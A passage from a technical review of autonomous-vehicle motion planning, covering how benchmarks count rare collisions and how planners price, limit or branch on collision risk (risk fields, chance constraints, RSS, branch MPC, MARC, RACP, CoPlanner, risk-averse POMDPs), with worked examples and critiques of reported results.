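Thresholds may also suit one place better than another. Canevaro and colleagues applied nuPlan's default thresholds to recorded human driving in four German cities and San Francisco, in scenes crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. The humans' score fell from about 90 to 65, mainly because safe manoeuvres counted as safety violations. For their own benchmark, they raised the longitudinal jerk limit from 4.13 to 6.0 metres per second cubed and halved the minimum TTC to 0.5 seconds. This is reasonable for judging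 planners by local driving habits, but a planner's score then partly reflects how much risk local drivers accept.

### Counting rare collisions

A planner that completes 100 runs without a collision may still have a true collision rate of about 3%. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of no collisions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when p is 2.95% and lower for any higher p, so 2.95% is the upper limit on the collision rate at 95% confidence.

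For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by that number. A clean record over the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used in 2023 would put the rate below about 0.27%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Small differences in collision rate take many test runs to detect. Dauner and colleagues reported an at-fault collision rate of about 2% for one of their planners, or roughly 22 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.0%, so a planner with a rate of 1.5% on a test of the same size would not be demonstrably safer. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 independent runs per planner.

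NAVSIM is deterministic, so rerunning a planner that always gives the same answer to the same scene produces an identical score. But when NAVSIM's developers trained one planner three times from different random starting points, its overall score varied with a standard deviation of 0.56 points out of 100, so a half-point lead of one planner over another may be due to chance.

These confidence limits apply only to driving that resembles the test scenes. NAVSIM excludes easy scenes, in which holding a constant speed and heading scores above 0.8. This cut the average score of that strategy from 79% to 22%. NAVSIM also excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, because many of those contained labelling errors. A collision rate on the remaining scenes can help rank planners, but it is not the rate to expect in ordinary driving.

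## How do planners put a price or a limit on collision risk?

A planner has to judge the collision risk of each candidate trajectory in advance, whereas benchmarks count collisions after they happen. The planner can add the risk to a cost function that also penalises delay and discomfort, or reject every trajectory whose collision probability exceeds a limit. It can also disregard probabilities and avoid everywhere that other road users could move within stated bounds on their behaviour. Designers often combine these methods.

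### Risk as a price

A planner that puts a price on risk minimises a weighted sum such as

cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × risk

Designers choose the weights. The risk term often comes from a risk field, a function that assigns a number to every point on the road, high near other vehicles and lower farther away.

Lu, Lin and Tian (2025), in *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing*, use a field with a static and a dynamic part. The static part for each vehicle is

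A × exp(−[(Δx/σₓ)² + (Δy/σᵧ)²]^β)

where Δx and Δy are the distances from the vehicle along and across its heading, σₓ and σᵧ set how far the field extends in each direction, A is its peak and β sets how sharply it falls. The dynamic part grows longer as the speed difference between the two cars increases. It is strongest ahead of a vehicle that is faster than the ego vehicle and behind one that is slower, because those are the places where the gap is closing.

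The optimiser minimises exposure to this field together with control effort and roughness. It must also keep the car inside a moving rectangle that contains no other vehicle. In simulation, a lane change took 2.84 seconds and 28.59 metres, less than with the traditional methods used for comparison. A change this quick isn't especially gentle, because moving 3.5 metres sideways in that time along a standard smooth curve (a fifth-order polynomial) takes a peak lateral acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared.

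A penalty on collision risk is not enough by itself to prevent a collision. In an invented example, a box lies in the middle of the car's intended path. The planner adds a risk penalty of w × exp(−d²) for passing the box at a sideways distance of d metres, and a penalty of d² for moving over that far. For any weight w above 1, the total is lowest at d = √(ln w), so the car leaves 1.5 metres at a weight of 10 and 2.1 metres at a weight of 100. At a weight of 1 or less, the total is lowest at d = 0, and the car drives into the box. A hard boundary around the box, such as a rectangle, prevents this at any weight.

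Putting a price on collision risk has two advantages over setting a limit. The planner can always rank the trajectories and choose the best one, even when every option is risky, and it will reduce risk further whenever that requires little sacrifice elsewhere. Under a limit of 5%, a plan with a 4.9% risk is as acceptable as one with a 0.1% risk.

### A risk field for weaving traffic

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning*, developed a field for weaving segments. These are stretches of expressway where an entry ramp leads straight on to an exit ramp, so that joining and leaving traffic must cross. In ordinary road conditions, another vehicle's contribution at a given point is

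E = m × exp[k cos ψ (β₁v + β₂a) + γvT/b] / r

Here m, v and a are the vehicle's mass, speed and acceleration, ψ is the angle between its direction of travel and the point, T is its reaction time and b is its hardest braking. Ma and colleagues fitted the constants k, β₁, β₂ and γ to aerial video of traffic.

The distance r is in seconds, based on how long the vehicle would need to reach the point. Sideways distance counts for much more than distance ahead, so at 15 metres per second, 1 metre to the side is equivalent to about 15 metres in front. The calculation takes r as the smallest value of √(distance² + 1.72t²) across the positions on the vehicle's predicted path, where distance is measured from each position to the point and t is the time until the vehicle reaches that position.

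Suppose a car in the next lane will cut in and reach a point 3.5 metres to its side in 2 seconds. Calculated from the car's present position, r would be 3.4 seconds. Using its predicted path reduces r to 2.6 seconds or less, which makes the field at least 30% stronger before the car starts to move over.

Ma and colleagues divide the road into half-metre cells for each moment of the plan and close every cell where this field exceeds 4. They set this ceiling at the lowest field strength among 30 recorded encounters with a short time to collision. They kept the field out of the cost because the optimisation would be slow and might settle on a poor solution. The field therefore works as a limit, and the planner uses the cost only to choose among paths through the open cells, based on duration, curvature and smoothness.

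One study compared planners in four scenes, each from a different type of traffic. On average, its planner drove 12.41% faster than the recorded human drivers, 8.20% faster than a planner trained by trial and error, and 25.20% faster than a standard optimiser, which picks a rough path and then smooths it. Lane changes took the study's planner 4.9 seconds on average, compared with about 7.1 for the humans and 8.8 for the optimiser. The optimiser did worst in a congested exit scene, where it chose a path based on the other vehicles' starting positions and then had to brake as they moved.

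The planner's ride was mostly smooth. Lateral acceleration stayed within 1 metre per second squared for most of each lane change and never reached 2, although the planner was not the best of the four on this measure. The ride was roughest at the start of the congested exit scene, where the planner accelerated hard to get through. The standard optimiser's speed fluctuated most, followed by the human drivers', but the human trajectories come from video, and errors in the measured positions can look like rough driving.

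The safety evidence is weaker. Ma and colleagues measured safety by the strength of their own field, and only their planner had to keep that field below the ceiling, which gave it an advantage on this measure. They reported no collision rates, and four scenes would be too few to estimate any.

### Turning a probability into a distance

A field strength of 4 has no direct meaning in terms of collisions. A chance constraint limits a probability instead. Li, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, require the gap to another car to exceed a fixed safe distance with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk limit. If the error in the other car's predicted position has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, this is equivalent to a simple rule about distance:

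predicted gap ≥ safe distance + z × σ

The multiplier z depends only on the risk limit. A Gaussian error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in one direction 5% of the time, so z is 1.645 for a limit of 5%. The planner can then solve an ordinary planning problem with slightly larger obstacles. The table gives the extra clearance for a position error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

| Risk limit for one check | z | Extra clearance |
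|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.82 m |
| 1% | 2.326 | 1.16 m |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 1.55 m |
| 0.025% | 3.481 | 1.74 m |
| 0.0001% | 4.753 | 2.38 m |

Making the collision-risk limit 50,000 times stricter, from 5% to one in a million, only about triples the clearance. Doubling the position error doubles the clearance at every limit. Better sensing and prediction can therefore reduce the clearance more than a looser limit can.

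A planner checks the risk of hitting each vehicle at each time step, so 10 other vehicles and 20 time steps require 200 checks. A 5% limit on each check does not keep the risk of the whole plan to 5%. One remedy is to divide the 5% evenly among the checks, which lowers each limit to 0.025% and raises the clearance from 0.82 to 1.74 metres. The total risk then stays within 5% because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

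The real collision rate then falls below 5%, usually far below, if the planner estimates the size of the errors correctly. If all 200 errors were independent and every gap were exactly at its minimum, the chance of at least one violation would be 4.88%. But errors persist from one moment to the next. A car that is half a metre closer than predicted after 2.0 seconds will probably still be closer than predicted after 2.1. If all 200 errors rose and fell together, the chance would be only 0.025%.

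Most gaps are also much larger than the minimum. A lorry 80 metres away gets the same share of the risk limit as a car alongside, and its share goes unused. A violation may only mean that the gap has shrunk below the safe distance, without a collision. The car also replans several times a second, so it can correct many errors before they matter. Splitting the limit evenly therefore guarantees that the limit is met, but often makes the car keep more clearance than it needs.

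Li and colleagues start from a joint constraint on all vehicles and time steps, but their optimiser solves a version that applies the full limit ε to each vehicle at each time step instead of splitting it among them. With two other vehicles and three time steps, as in their first test scene, a 5% limit could allow a total risk of about 26% if the errors were independent and all six gaps were at their minimum. Comparing two planners with "a 5% risk limit" therefore requires knowing what the 5% applies to.

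Extra clearance suits small errors around one expected path but is less useful when the uncertainty is about a decision, such as whether a driver will yield. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, model human drivers as choosing from a finite set of decisions. They argue that staying safe against every possible decision makes a planner too cautious when some decisions are very unlikely, and they use chance constraints to permit violations in those cases. Like value at risk (VaR), a chance constraint ignores severity, so a planner that allows a 5% chance of violation may disregard a 4% chance that the other driver accelerates.

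Börve and colleagues also distinguish limits on each time step from limits on the whole horizon. If a driver has an independent 3% chance of closing the gap at each of ten steps, every step passes a 5% limit. Over all ten steps the chance is 26%, so the plan would fail a 5% limit on the whole horizon.

### Computing the collision probability

The distance rule treats the gap as a single number, but real cars are roughly rectangular, and both their positions and headings are uncertain. Planners usually handle this with Monte Carlo sampling. They draw many possible positions and headings for the other car and count how many would make it overlap with the ego vehicle.

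Sampling is simple but noisy. If the true collision probability is 5%, estimates from 1,000 draws will mostly fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. If it is 0.025%, there is a 78% chance that no draw will contain a collision and the estimate will be zero. Checking small limits, such as those from an even split, therefore requires far more draws.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, avoid sampling by covering each car with a row of overlapping circles. For N circles on a car of length l and width w, the smallest radius that covers the whole rectangle is

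r = √((l / 2N)² + w² / 4)

For each possible position of the other car, the method finds the headings at which a circle covering part of one car would overlap a circle covering part of the other. It then adds up the probabilities of all these combinations of position and heading. The circles completely cover both cars, so whenever the cars overlap, their circles do too. For a given distribution of errors, the method therefore never underestimates the collision probability, apart from small numerical errors.

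Representing a car as a set of circles can overestimate collision risk, because the circles also cover some empty road. On a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a single circle would extend 1.5 metres beyond each side, while three circles would extend only 0.27 metres. This matters most when cars pass closely. In a simulated pass between oncoming cars, the collision probabilities estimated with two and three circles differed by up to about 10 percentage points. Using more than three circles brought little further improvement.

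Tolksdorf and colleagues considered sampling reasonably stable with 10,000 draws, but this took about 23 times as long as using three circles. They then ran a planner with 1,000 draws eight times on the same scene, in which it had to overtake a slow car. The planner drove differently each time, with rapid changes in speed and heading, and in four of the runs it became unable to find a plan that satisfied the risk limit. The same trajectory can meet the limit on one estimate and exceed it on the next, which disrupts the optimisation.

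With three circles, the planner overtook smoothly, always had an acceptable plan, and left more room when the other car's position was less certain. How a planner computes risk can therefore affect how smooth the ride is, even if the risk limit stays the same.

### Tightening and loosening the limit

Li and colleagues tested five risk limits in one simulated urban scene. The ego vehicle travelled at 10 m/s, starting 10 metres behind a car travelling at 8 m/s. In the next lane, a third car started 30 metres behind the ego vehicle and travelled at 9 m/s. The ego vehicle changed lanes earlier when the risk limit was stricter.

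The distance rule explains why a stricter risk limit can make a car act earlier instead of holding it back. The fixed safe distance is 6 metres, and the position error has a variance of 0.9 square metres, or a standard deviation of 0.95 metres. If that error stayed constant, the minimum gap would be 7.6 metres at a risk limit of 5% and 8.9 metres at 0.1%. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second, the car would reach the larger gap about 0.7 seconds sooner.

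Li and colleagues reported no collision rates for this test, so it is unclear how much a stricter limit improves safety. To simplify the scene, they kept only every other car's most probable manoeuvre, which was to continue in its lane. The limit therefore covered errors in position but not lane changes. A planner that drops unlikely manoeuvres before applying a 5% limit accepts the risk from those manoeuvres in addition to the 5%.

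Ma and colleagues found a trade-off between speed and smoothness when they varied the ceiling on their field in one scene with a car joining from an entry ramp. At a ceiling of 3, the car was slow and cautious. At 6, it was faster but accelerated too sharply along and across the road. The ceiling of 4 that they took from recorded traffic avoided both problems, and they suggested a higher one for vehicles that carry only cargo.

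A limit can also leave the planner with no acceptable trajectory. Li and colleagues prove that if their planner finds an acceptable plan at the start, it will continue to find one. The proof assumes a cautious fallback policy that always satisfies the constraints and eventually reaches the goal. That assumption may be hard to meet in dense traffic.

### Planning for everything a driver could do

Robust planning doesn't use probabilities. The designers state what other road users might do, and the planner must stay safe against all of it. The usual tool is a reachable set, which contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time. If a car at position p travels at speed v and can brake at up to b or accelerate at up to a, then after t seconds it must be between

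p + vt − ½bt² and p + vt + ½at²

as long as it has not stopped or reached its top speed. The planner computes this range for each time step, adds the length and width of the car, and keeps out of the resulting area.

The range grows with the square of time. On a road where tyre grip limits acceleration and braking to about 7 metres per second squared, the range is 43 metres long after 2.5 seconds. If the planner assumes that the driver will stay within 1 metre per second squared, the range is only 6.25 metres long. The choice of acceleration limit therefore largely determines how cautious the planner is.

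Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, makes such bounds explicit. Its rule for following another car assumes the worst within them: the leader brakes as hard as it can, while the follower accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking it then guarantees, and b_f is the hardest braking of the car in front.

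Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the follower may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4, and the leader may brake at 8. The follower covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres before it brakes. It is then travelling at 16 metres per second and needs 32 metres to stop. The leader stops in 14.1 metres. The required gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres, which the follower covers in 1.7 seconds at its initial speed.

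If the leader's hardest braking were 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, the gap would fall to 11.6 metres. If ice reduced the follower's braking to 2 while the leader still had full grip, the gap would rise to 57.7 metres. The guarantee holds only if these assumptions do. Like the at-fault rules that benchmarks use, it covers only the ego vehicle's own responsibility. A car that follows RSS should not cause a collision, but another driver can still run into it.

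### A forced merge with three planners

*Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares how different bounds affect the same planner. It simulates a car travelling at 30 metres per second in a motorway lane that ends after 177.5 metres. In the lane the car must join, two cars are 10 and 50 metres behind it, also travelling at 30 metres per second. The nearer one then suddenly accelerates.

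All three planners used model predictive control (MPC) but differed in the accelerations they allowed for from other cars. The deterministic planner assumed the other cars would keep a constant speed. The robust planner allowed for any acceleration up to the limit of tyre grip. The uncertainty-aware planner used the hardest acceleration and braking it had observed from each car, and widened these bounds whenever the car exceeded them. Each planner ran 300 times with random behaviour modelled on recorded German motorway traffic.

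| Planner | Successful merges | Where it merged | Average closest gap to the nearer car | Average peak acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 92% | in front of both cars | 0.15 m | 2.50 m/s² |
| Robust | 100% | behind both cars | 82.3 m | 4.82 m/s² |
| Uncertainty-aware | 100% | in front of both cars | 4.06 m | 1.28 m/s² |

The robust planner's only option was to brake hard and let the other two cars pass. They were 40 metres apart, and within 2.5 seconds their reachable sets covered the whole space between them. The nearer car's set also extended past any position that the ego vehicle could reach by accelerating. In this case, caution led to a rougher ride as well as a later merge.

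The uncertainty-aware planner did best on efficiency and smoothness, and after 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate in this scene is probably below 1%. However, a merge counted as successful as long as the car avoided the other cars and the edge of the road. Zhou and colleagues set the required clearance very low, at 0.1 metres in the trajectory optimiser, to make the test demanding. At 30 metres per second, the car behind would cover a gap of 4.06 metres in about 0.14 seconds. RSS would require a gap of 79 metres with the same parameters as in the earlier example.

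The planner's bounds also reflect only the accelerations it has already observed. If a driver holds a steady speed for ten seconds and then brakes hard, the braking falls outside the bounds until it has begun. Zhou and colleagues partly tested for this by varying the number of accelerations the planner had observed beforehand, from 4 to 16,384. It merged successfully in every run, and its gaps and peak acceleration stabilised as the number grew. But they drew these observations from the same distribution as the accelerations in the test, so the results do not show how the planner would perform with a driver whose behaviour suddenly changes.

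## How can a planner prepare for several possible futures at once?

A robust planner looks for one trajectory that stays safe whatever the other drivers do. It doesn't account for what the car will learn in the next second or two, as another driver either slows down to yield or keeps coming. A planner that anticipates this can make a short plan that suits both cases and leave the rest open until the driver's behaviour shows which case applies.

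### Beliefs about hidden intentions

The general model for this kind of problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, define it by its possible states, actions and observations, together with a model of how actions change the state, a model of what the sensors report in each state, and a cost for each action in each state. In driving, the state includes every driver's intention as well as everyone's position and speed. Since the planner can't observe the whole state, it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After taking action a and observing z, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

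new belief in x′ ∝ O(z | x′) × Σ T(x′ | x, a) × old belief in x, summed over all states x

T is the probability that the action leads from state x to state x′, and O is the probability of the observation in x′.

In an invented example, the planner starts with a 50% probability that another driver will yield. It predicts that after half a second the driver's car will travel at 9 metres per second if the driver yields and at 10 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. A measured speed of 9.2 raises the probability of yielding to 77%. Half a second later, the predicted speeds are 8 if the driver yields and 10 otherwise, and a measurement of 8.3 raises the probability to 99.9%.

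An exact solution to a POMDP gives the best action for every belief the car might hold, but it takes far too long to compute. With only five actions and three possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan has to cover about 577 billion sequences. Approximate solvers examine a sample of these sequences. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2024) argue in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* that such solvers still need coarse actions and time steps, which makes them poorly suited to fast-changing traffic.

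### A few manoeuvres, simulated forward

Multipolicy planners simplify the problem by choosing among whole manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane, changing lanes or slowing to yield. The planner simulates the next few seconds of each manoeuvre under several combinations of the other drivers' intentions, so six manoeuvres and four combinations require 24 simulations. All the simulated cars react to one another. The planner then scores the results and picks the best manoeuvre.

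EPSILON, a multipolicy planner from 2021, uses more detailed driver models in these simulations, and its developers also tested it in real-world driving. In *MARC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) identify a weakness that EPSILON shares with similar planners. These planners consider several futures when choosing a manoeuvre, but the module that then computes the exact trajectory receives only one. When the forecast changes, the planner may switch manoeuvres abruptly.

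### One first stretch, several continuations

Contingency planning keeps the different futures in the trajectory itself. The planner computes one shared first stretch, up to a branching time t_b, and a separate continuation for each future λ. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, write the quantity to minimise as

cost of the shared stretch + Σ p(λ) × cost of the continuation for λ

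where p(λ) is the probability of that future. The shared stretch has to be acceptable in every future, while each continuation only has to suit its own. Branch MPC applies this within model predictive control (MPC). It gives every future its own sequence of steering and acceleration commands, but forces the sequences to be identical until t_b, because the car can't yet tell which future is coming.

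Suppose the ego vehicle is 60 metres from a junction, travelling at 15 metres per second. Another car will probably turn off before the junction, but it may cross, in which case the ego vehicle has to stop. After one second, the ego vehicle can tell which the other car will do.

| Plan | Braking in the first second | Braking after that if the other car crosses | Speed after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
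| Guard against crossing from the start | 1.88 m/s² | 1.88 m/s² | 13.1 m/s |
| Assume that the other car turns off | none | 2.50 m/s² | 15 m/s |
| Contingency plan | 1.00 m/s² | 2.15 m/s² | 14 m/s |

The contingency plan postpones most of the braking, so the ego vehicle loses less speed than under the fully cautious plan if the other car turns off. If the other car crosses, the ego vehicle brakes harder than under the cautious plan but more gently than under the optimistic one. Postponing the decision doesn't normally make braking both later and gentler than under either plan.

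Bouzidi and colleagues simulated nearly this situation, once with the other car turning off and once with it crossing. A planner that guarded against the five most probable predictions did best when the car crossed and worst when it turned off. A planner that used only the most probable prediction needed emergency braking when the car crossed. Their branch MPC planner estimated that the uncertainty would last 0.8 seconds, braked slightly at first and did well in both runs. A version that always assumed the uncertainty would end at the next time step braked later and gave a much less comfortable ride.

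At shorter range, the car may be able to stop only if it has prepared. If the junction is 25 metres away, a car that holds its speed for one second has 10 metres left and would need to brake at 11.25 metres per second squared, but tyres can manage only about 7. To be able to stop after that second, the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more during the shared stretch. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a planner reactive if it responds to a danger only after detecting it, and proactive if it keeps a response available while the outcome is still open. A reactive planner may detect the danger too late to avoid a collision.

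### MARC: a tree of trajectories

MARC, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, combines multipolicy and contingency planning. A neural network predicts several paths for each nearby vehicle and the probability of each path. The planner converts these into intentions, such as keeping the lane or slowing down. For each manoeuvre the ego vehicle could make, the planner simulates the combinations of intentions that might lead to danger and leaves out irrelevant vehicles.

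If a simulated future fails a safety check, MARC simulates it again with a fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking or pulling over. This manoeuvre avoids every area the other vehicles might occupy. MARC builds these areas from the paths its neural network predicts, so they don't cover movements the network failed to predict.

The planner then arranges the simulated futures for each manoeuvre as a tree. It sets the branching time at the latest moment when the ego vehicle's trajectories across the futures are all still within a set distance of one another, up to a fixed maximum. Branching late leaves the optimiser with fewer variables, and Li and colleagues argue that it also gives the car more time to respond smoothly. However, the rule compares only the car's own motion and does not check whether the car will know by then which future is happening.

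MARC gives dangerous branches more weight by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), read as a worst-case expected cost. It uses the branch weights that maximize the expected safety cost, provided that they add up to 1 and that no weight exceeds the branch's probability multiplied by 1/(1 − α), where α is the CVaR level.

Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in with probability 0.1, at a safety cost of 50, and otherwise stays in its lane, at a cost of 2. At level 0, the weights equal the probabilities and the weighted cost is 6.8. At level 0.8, the planner may multiply a probability by up to five, so it treats the cut-in as a 50% chance and the weighted cost is 26. At level 0.9 or above, it plans as if the cut-in were certain. These weights affect only the safety costs, while comfort and progress count fully in every branch, however improbable.

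MARC alternates between two steps because the best trajectories depend on the weights, and the weights depend on which trajectories are dangerous. It first holds the weights fixed and improves the whole tree of trajectories by repeatedly replacing the problem with a simpler quadratic one. It then holds the trajectories fixed and finds new weights with a linear program.

Solving a convex problem at each step does not by itself guarantee that this procedure converges, although Li and colleagues state that it does. If all the weight falls on one branch, the next trajectories may protect against it so strongly that another branch becomes more dangerous, and the weight can then jump back and forth. In their tests, MARC ran at a steady 20 cycles per second on a desktop computer. It optimised a tree for each manoeuvre, then chose the manoeuvre with the best combined score for safety, speed, route,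 risk and remaining uncertainty.

### How MARC performed in 2023

Li and colleagues compared MARC with EPSILON in their own simulator, giving both planners the same predictions. In highway traffic, MARC's root-mean-square (RMS) acceleration was 0.34 metres per second squared, against 0.70 for EPSILON, and its peak acceleration was 1.09 against 2.78. Its average speed was slightly higher, at 7.61 metres per second against 7.41. MARC's ride was therefore much smoother and no slower, but the comparison covers a single traffic scenario and includes no measure of variation between runs.

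In another scenario, the researchers added errors to the predictions so that a car staying in its lane seemed likely to change lanes. EPSILON switched manoeuvres and braked suddenly, while MARC kept to its plan. In a third scenario, a car cut in. MARC finished in 12.56 seconds and EPSILON in 19.90, but the difference in time doesn't measure efficiency because their average speeds imply that MARC covered about 91 metres and EPSILON about 137.

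Li and colleagues ran four versions of MARC 100 times each to find out which parts mattered. In these runs, a neighbouring car forced its way in, and the ego vehicle could only stay in its lane and yield.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Average peak braking | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branching | 83% | 3.48 m/s² | 1.37 m |
| Fixed branching time | 93% | 2.52 m/s² | 2.53 m |
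| Dynamic branching time | 96% | 1.63 m/s² | 3.45 m |
| Dynamic branching time and risk weights | 100% | 1.14 m/s² | 4.12 m |

Branching made the planner respond earlier and so brake more gently, because it no longer waited until a cut-in was the most probable prediction. The difference between 83 and 96 successes out of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.01 in Fisher's exact test). The difference between 96 and 100 could easily be due to chance (p about 0.12), so the test does not establish that the risk weights prevent collisions.

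With the risk weights, the planner braked more gently and kept a larger gap. But this test favours caution, because yielding was always the right response and Li and colleagues did not report speed or progress. A planner that braked early for every neighbouring car might have scored just as well. Li and colleagues planned to run road tests later.

### How long to keep the options open

Mustafa and colleagues studied the choice of branching time. Their planner, RACP, samples many shared stretches and continuations, and rejects any whose risk exceeds a limit. It calculates risk as collision probability multiplied by severity, which depends on the two vehicles' masses and relative speed. It also updates the probabilities of each driver's possible intentions from the observed motion, and weights the continuations by them.

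One experiment tested branching times from 0.2 seconds to the full 5-second horizon at a simulated T-junction with two other cars, with 100 runs for each time. The later the planner branched, the more it behaved like a robust planner, and at 5 seconds the two were the same. Earlier branching gave higher speeds but more risk. With branching times of 2 seconds or less, the car sometimes had no available trajectory that met the risk limit.

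A fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds worked almost as well as one chosen with knowledge of the drivers' true intentions, with the car covering an average of 91.3 metres rather than 91.7. MARC's rule for choosing the time gave 88.8 metres and slightly less risk. Without regular belief updates, progress with the same 2.4-second branching time fell to 85.6 metres, so the updates seem to have mattered more in this scene than finding the exact moment to branch.

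Postponement also had drawbacks at the T-junction. A robust planner covered 83.2 metres, about 9% less than RACP, but its peak acceleration or braking averaged only 1.24 metres per second squared, against 2.93 for RACP. It also kept a larger minimum distance, 2.08 metres against 1.58. Neither planner collided. A planner that considered only the most probable intentions covered 96.6 metres with an average peak of 1.42, but it collided in some runs, and a low peak can result from failing to brake for a hazard.

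In 2024 Bouzidi and colleagues tested 100 random highway merges. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model with randomly chosen settings, and each plan covered the next 4 seconds. A merge counted as aborted if the car became stuck in the merging lane.

| Planner | Merged | Aborted | Collided | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable future only | 89% | 5% | 6% | 22 ms |
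| One plan for the five most probable futures | 86% | 14% | 0% | 73 ms |
| Branch MPC, two selected futures, immediate branching | 89% | 9% | 2% | 73 ms |
| Branch MPC, two selected futures, adaptive branching | 94% | 5% | 1% | 64 ms |

The planner that used a single trajectory to guard against five possible futures was the only one without a collision, but it aborted about one merge in seven. Adaptive branching aborted one in twenty and had one collision. The difference in aborted merges is borderline statistically significant (p about 0.05), and 100 runs are too few to distinguish one collision from none.

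Bouzidi and colleagues set the branching time by estimating when the car will be able to tell the predictions apart. They use the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared difference between their means divided by 8σ². If σ is 0.5 metres and the threshold is 0.5, the planner branches when the two predicted positions are 1 metre apart. Better sensing reduces σ, so the car can commit sooner.

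### Branches multiply

If each of n drivers has m possible intentions, there are mⁿ joint futures. With three intentions each, two drivers produce 9 futures, five produce 243 and ten produce 59,049. Five drivers who could each change intention once during the plan would also produce 59,049.

Planning for even a few futures strains a computer that has to replan several times a second. When Bouzidi and colleagues chose futures by probability alone, average solving time rose from 50 milliseconds for two futures to 92 for three and 167 for four. Their plans use 100-millisecond steps, so planning for four futures was too slow to repeat at every step. RACP's computing time rose less steeply, from 135 milliseconds with one other vehicle to 204 with three, and its developers expect to reduce it by evaluating trajectories in parallel.

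Planners therefore must leave out most futures. Bouzidi and colleagues group predictions according to whether they call for different responses from the ego vehicle. For example, another car might pass in front of the ego vehicle in one prediction and behind it in another. A line between the car's two predicted positions at the same moment will then cross the ego vehicle's previous plan, so the planner puts the predictions in separate groups. From each group, it keeps the prediction with the highest combination of collision risk and probability. With immediate branching, two futures chosen this way led to about as many successful merges as the three or four most probable ones.

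Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, reduce the number of optimisation problems a planner must solve. Their original planner decides whether to pass each obstacle on the left or the right by solving one problem for every combination, or 16 for four obstacles. They trained a neural network to propose the best combination, so the planner solves only the problems for that combination and the one it used last.

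This cut computing time from 35.5 milliseconds on 16 processor threads to 18.6 milliseconds on one. The original planner succeeded in 97 of 100 simulated runs and the faster one in 90, but this difference may be due to chance. The test used a slow vehicle in a wide corridor, with obstacles that did not react to it. It also dealt with which side to pass obstacles on rather than with drivers' hidden intentions, so the saving may not carry over to a tree of drivers' decisions.

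Zheng and colleagues point out that the safety constraints in branch MPC cover only the futures included in the tree, and only up to the end of the plan. They recommend requiring each branch to end in a state from which a simpler safety controller can keep the car safe. They also found in their review that planners tend to use formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely mostly on testing for unfamiliar situations. Zheng and colleagues call for standard benchmarks and for designs that combine branching plans with reactive safety controllers.

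### Learned branches and cautious beliefs

*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generates the branches with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into trajectories step by step. The model produces three versions of the next 4 seconds for the ego vehicle and its neighbours together, then continues each in three ways up to 8 seconds. The planner scores each of the ego vehicle's continuations against all three futures that share its first 4 seconds, and picks the continuation with the highest average score.

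On 1,118 scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark with reactive traffic, CoPlanner scored 79.0 out of 100, compared with 75.3 for Diffusion Planner, a similar planner without the shared stretch. Adding a step to both that refines the chosen trajectory narrowed the gap, with CoPlanner at 93.1 and Diffusion Planner at 92.9. On a smaller set of hard scenarios, again with refinement and reactive traffic, CoPlanner scored 78.6 and Diffusion Planner 82.0.

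Averaging over several futures improved comfort most clearly. When Zhong and colleagues scored plans over 8 seconds against a single future, the comfort score was 89.0, and averaging over several futures raised it to 94.3. They suggest that the single long forecast made the car brake early for distant events that might never happen. The collision score (higher is better) fell slightly, from 98.7 to 98.3.

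RACP requires the shared stretch of its plan to be safe against every predicted intention. In CoPlanner, the futures in a group share the same neighbour motion as well as the same plan for the first 4 seconds, so the planner does not test that stretch against a neighbour who behaves differently during it. It relies on replanning if that happens. CoPlanner also gives all three futures equal weight, whatever their probability, and has no separate term for tail risk. Zhong and colleagues list the fixed branching time and the missing probabilities among its limitations.

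Pariente and Indelman return to the full POMDP and make it risk-averse by replacing the average cost over the belief at each step with its CVaR. The planner therefore scores each action by its cost in the worst cases among the possible current states. They still add up these step costs and average over future observations as usual, so existing POMDP solvers need only a new cost calculation. The method does not control the tail of the total cost, so it may underestimate the risk when bad outcomes at successive steps tend to occur together.

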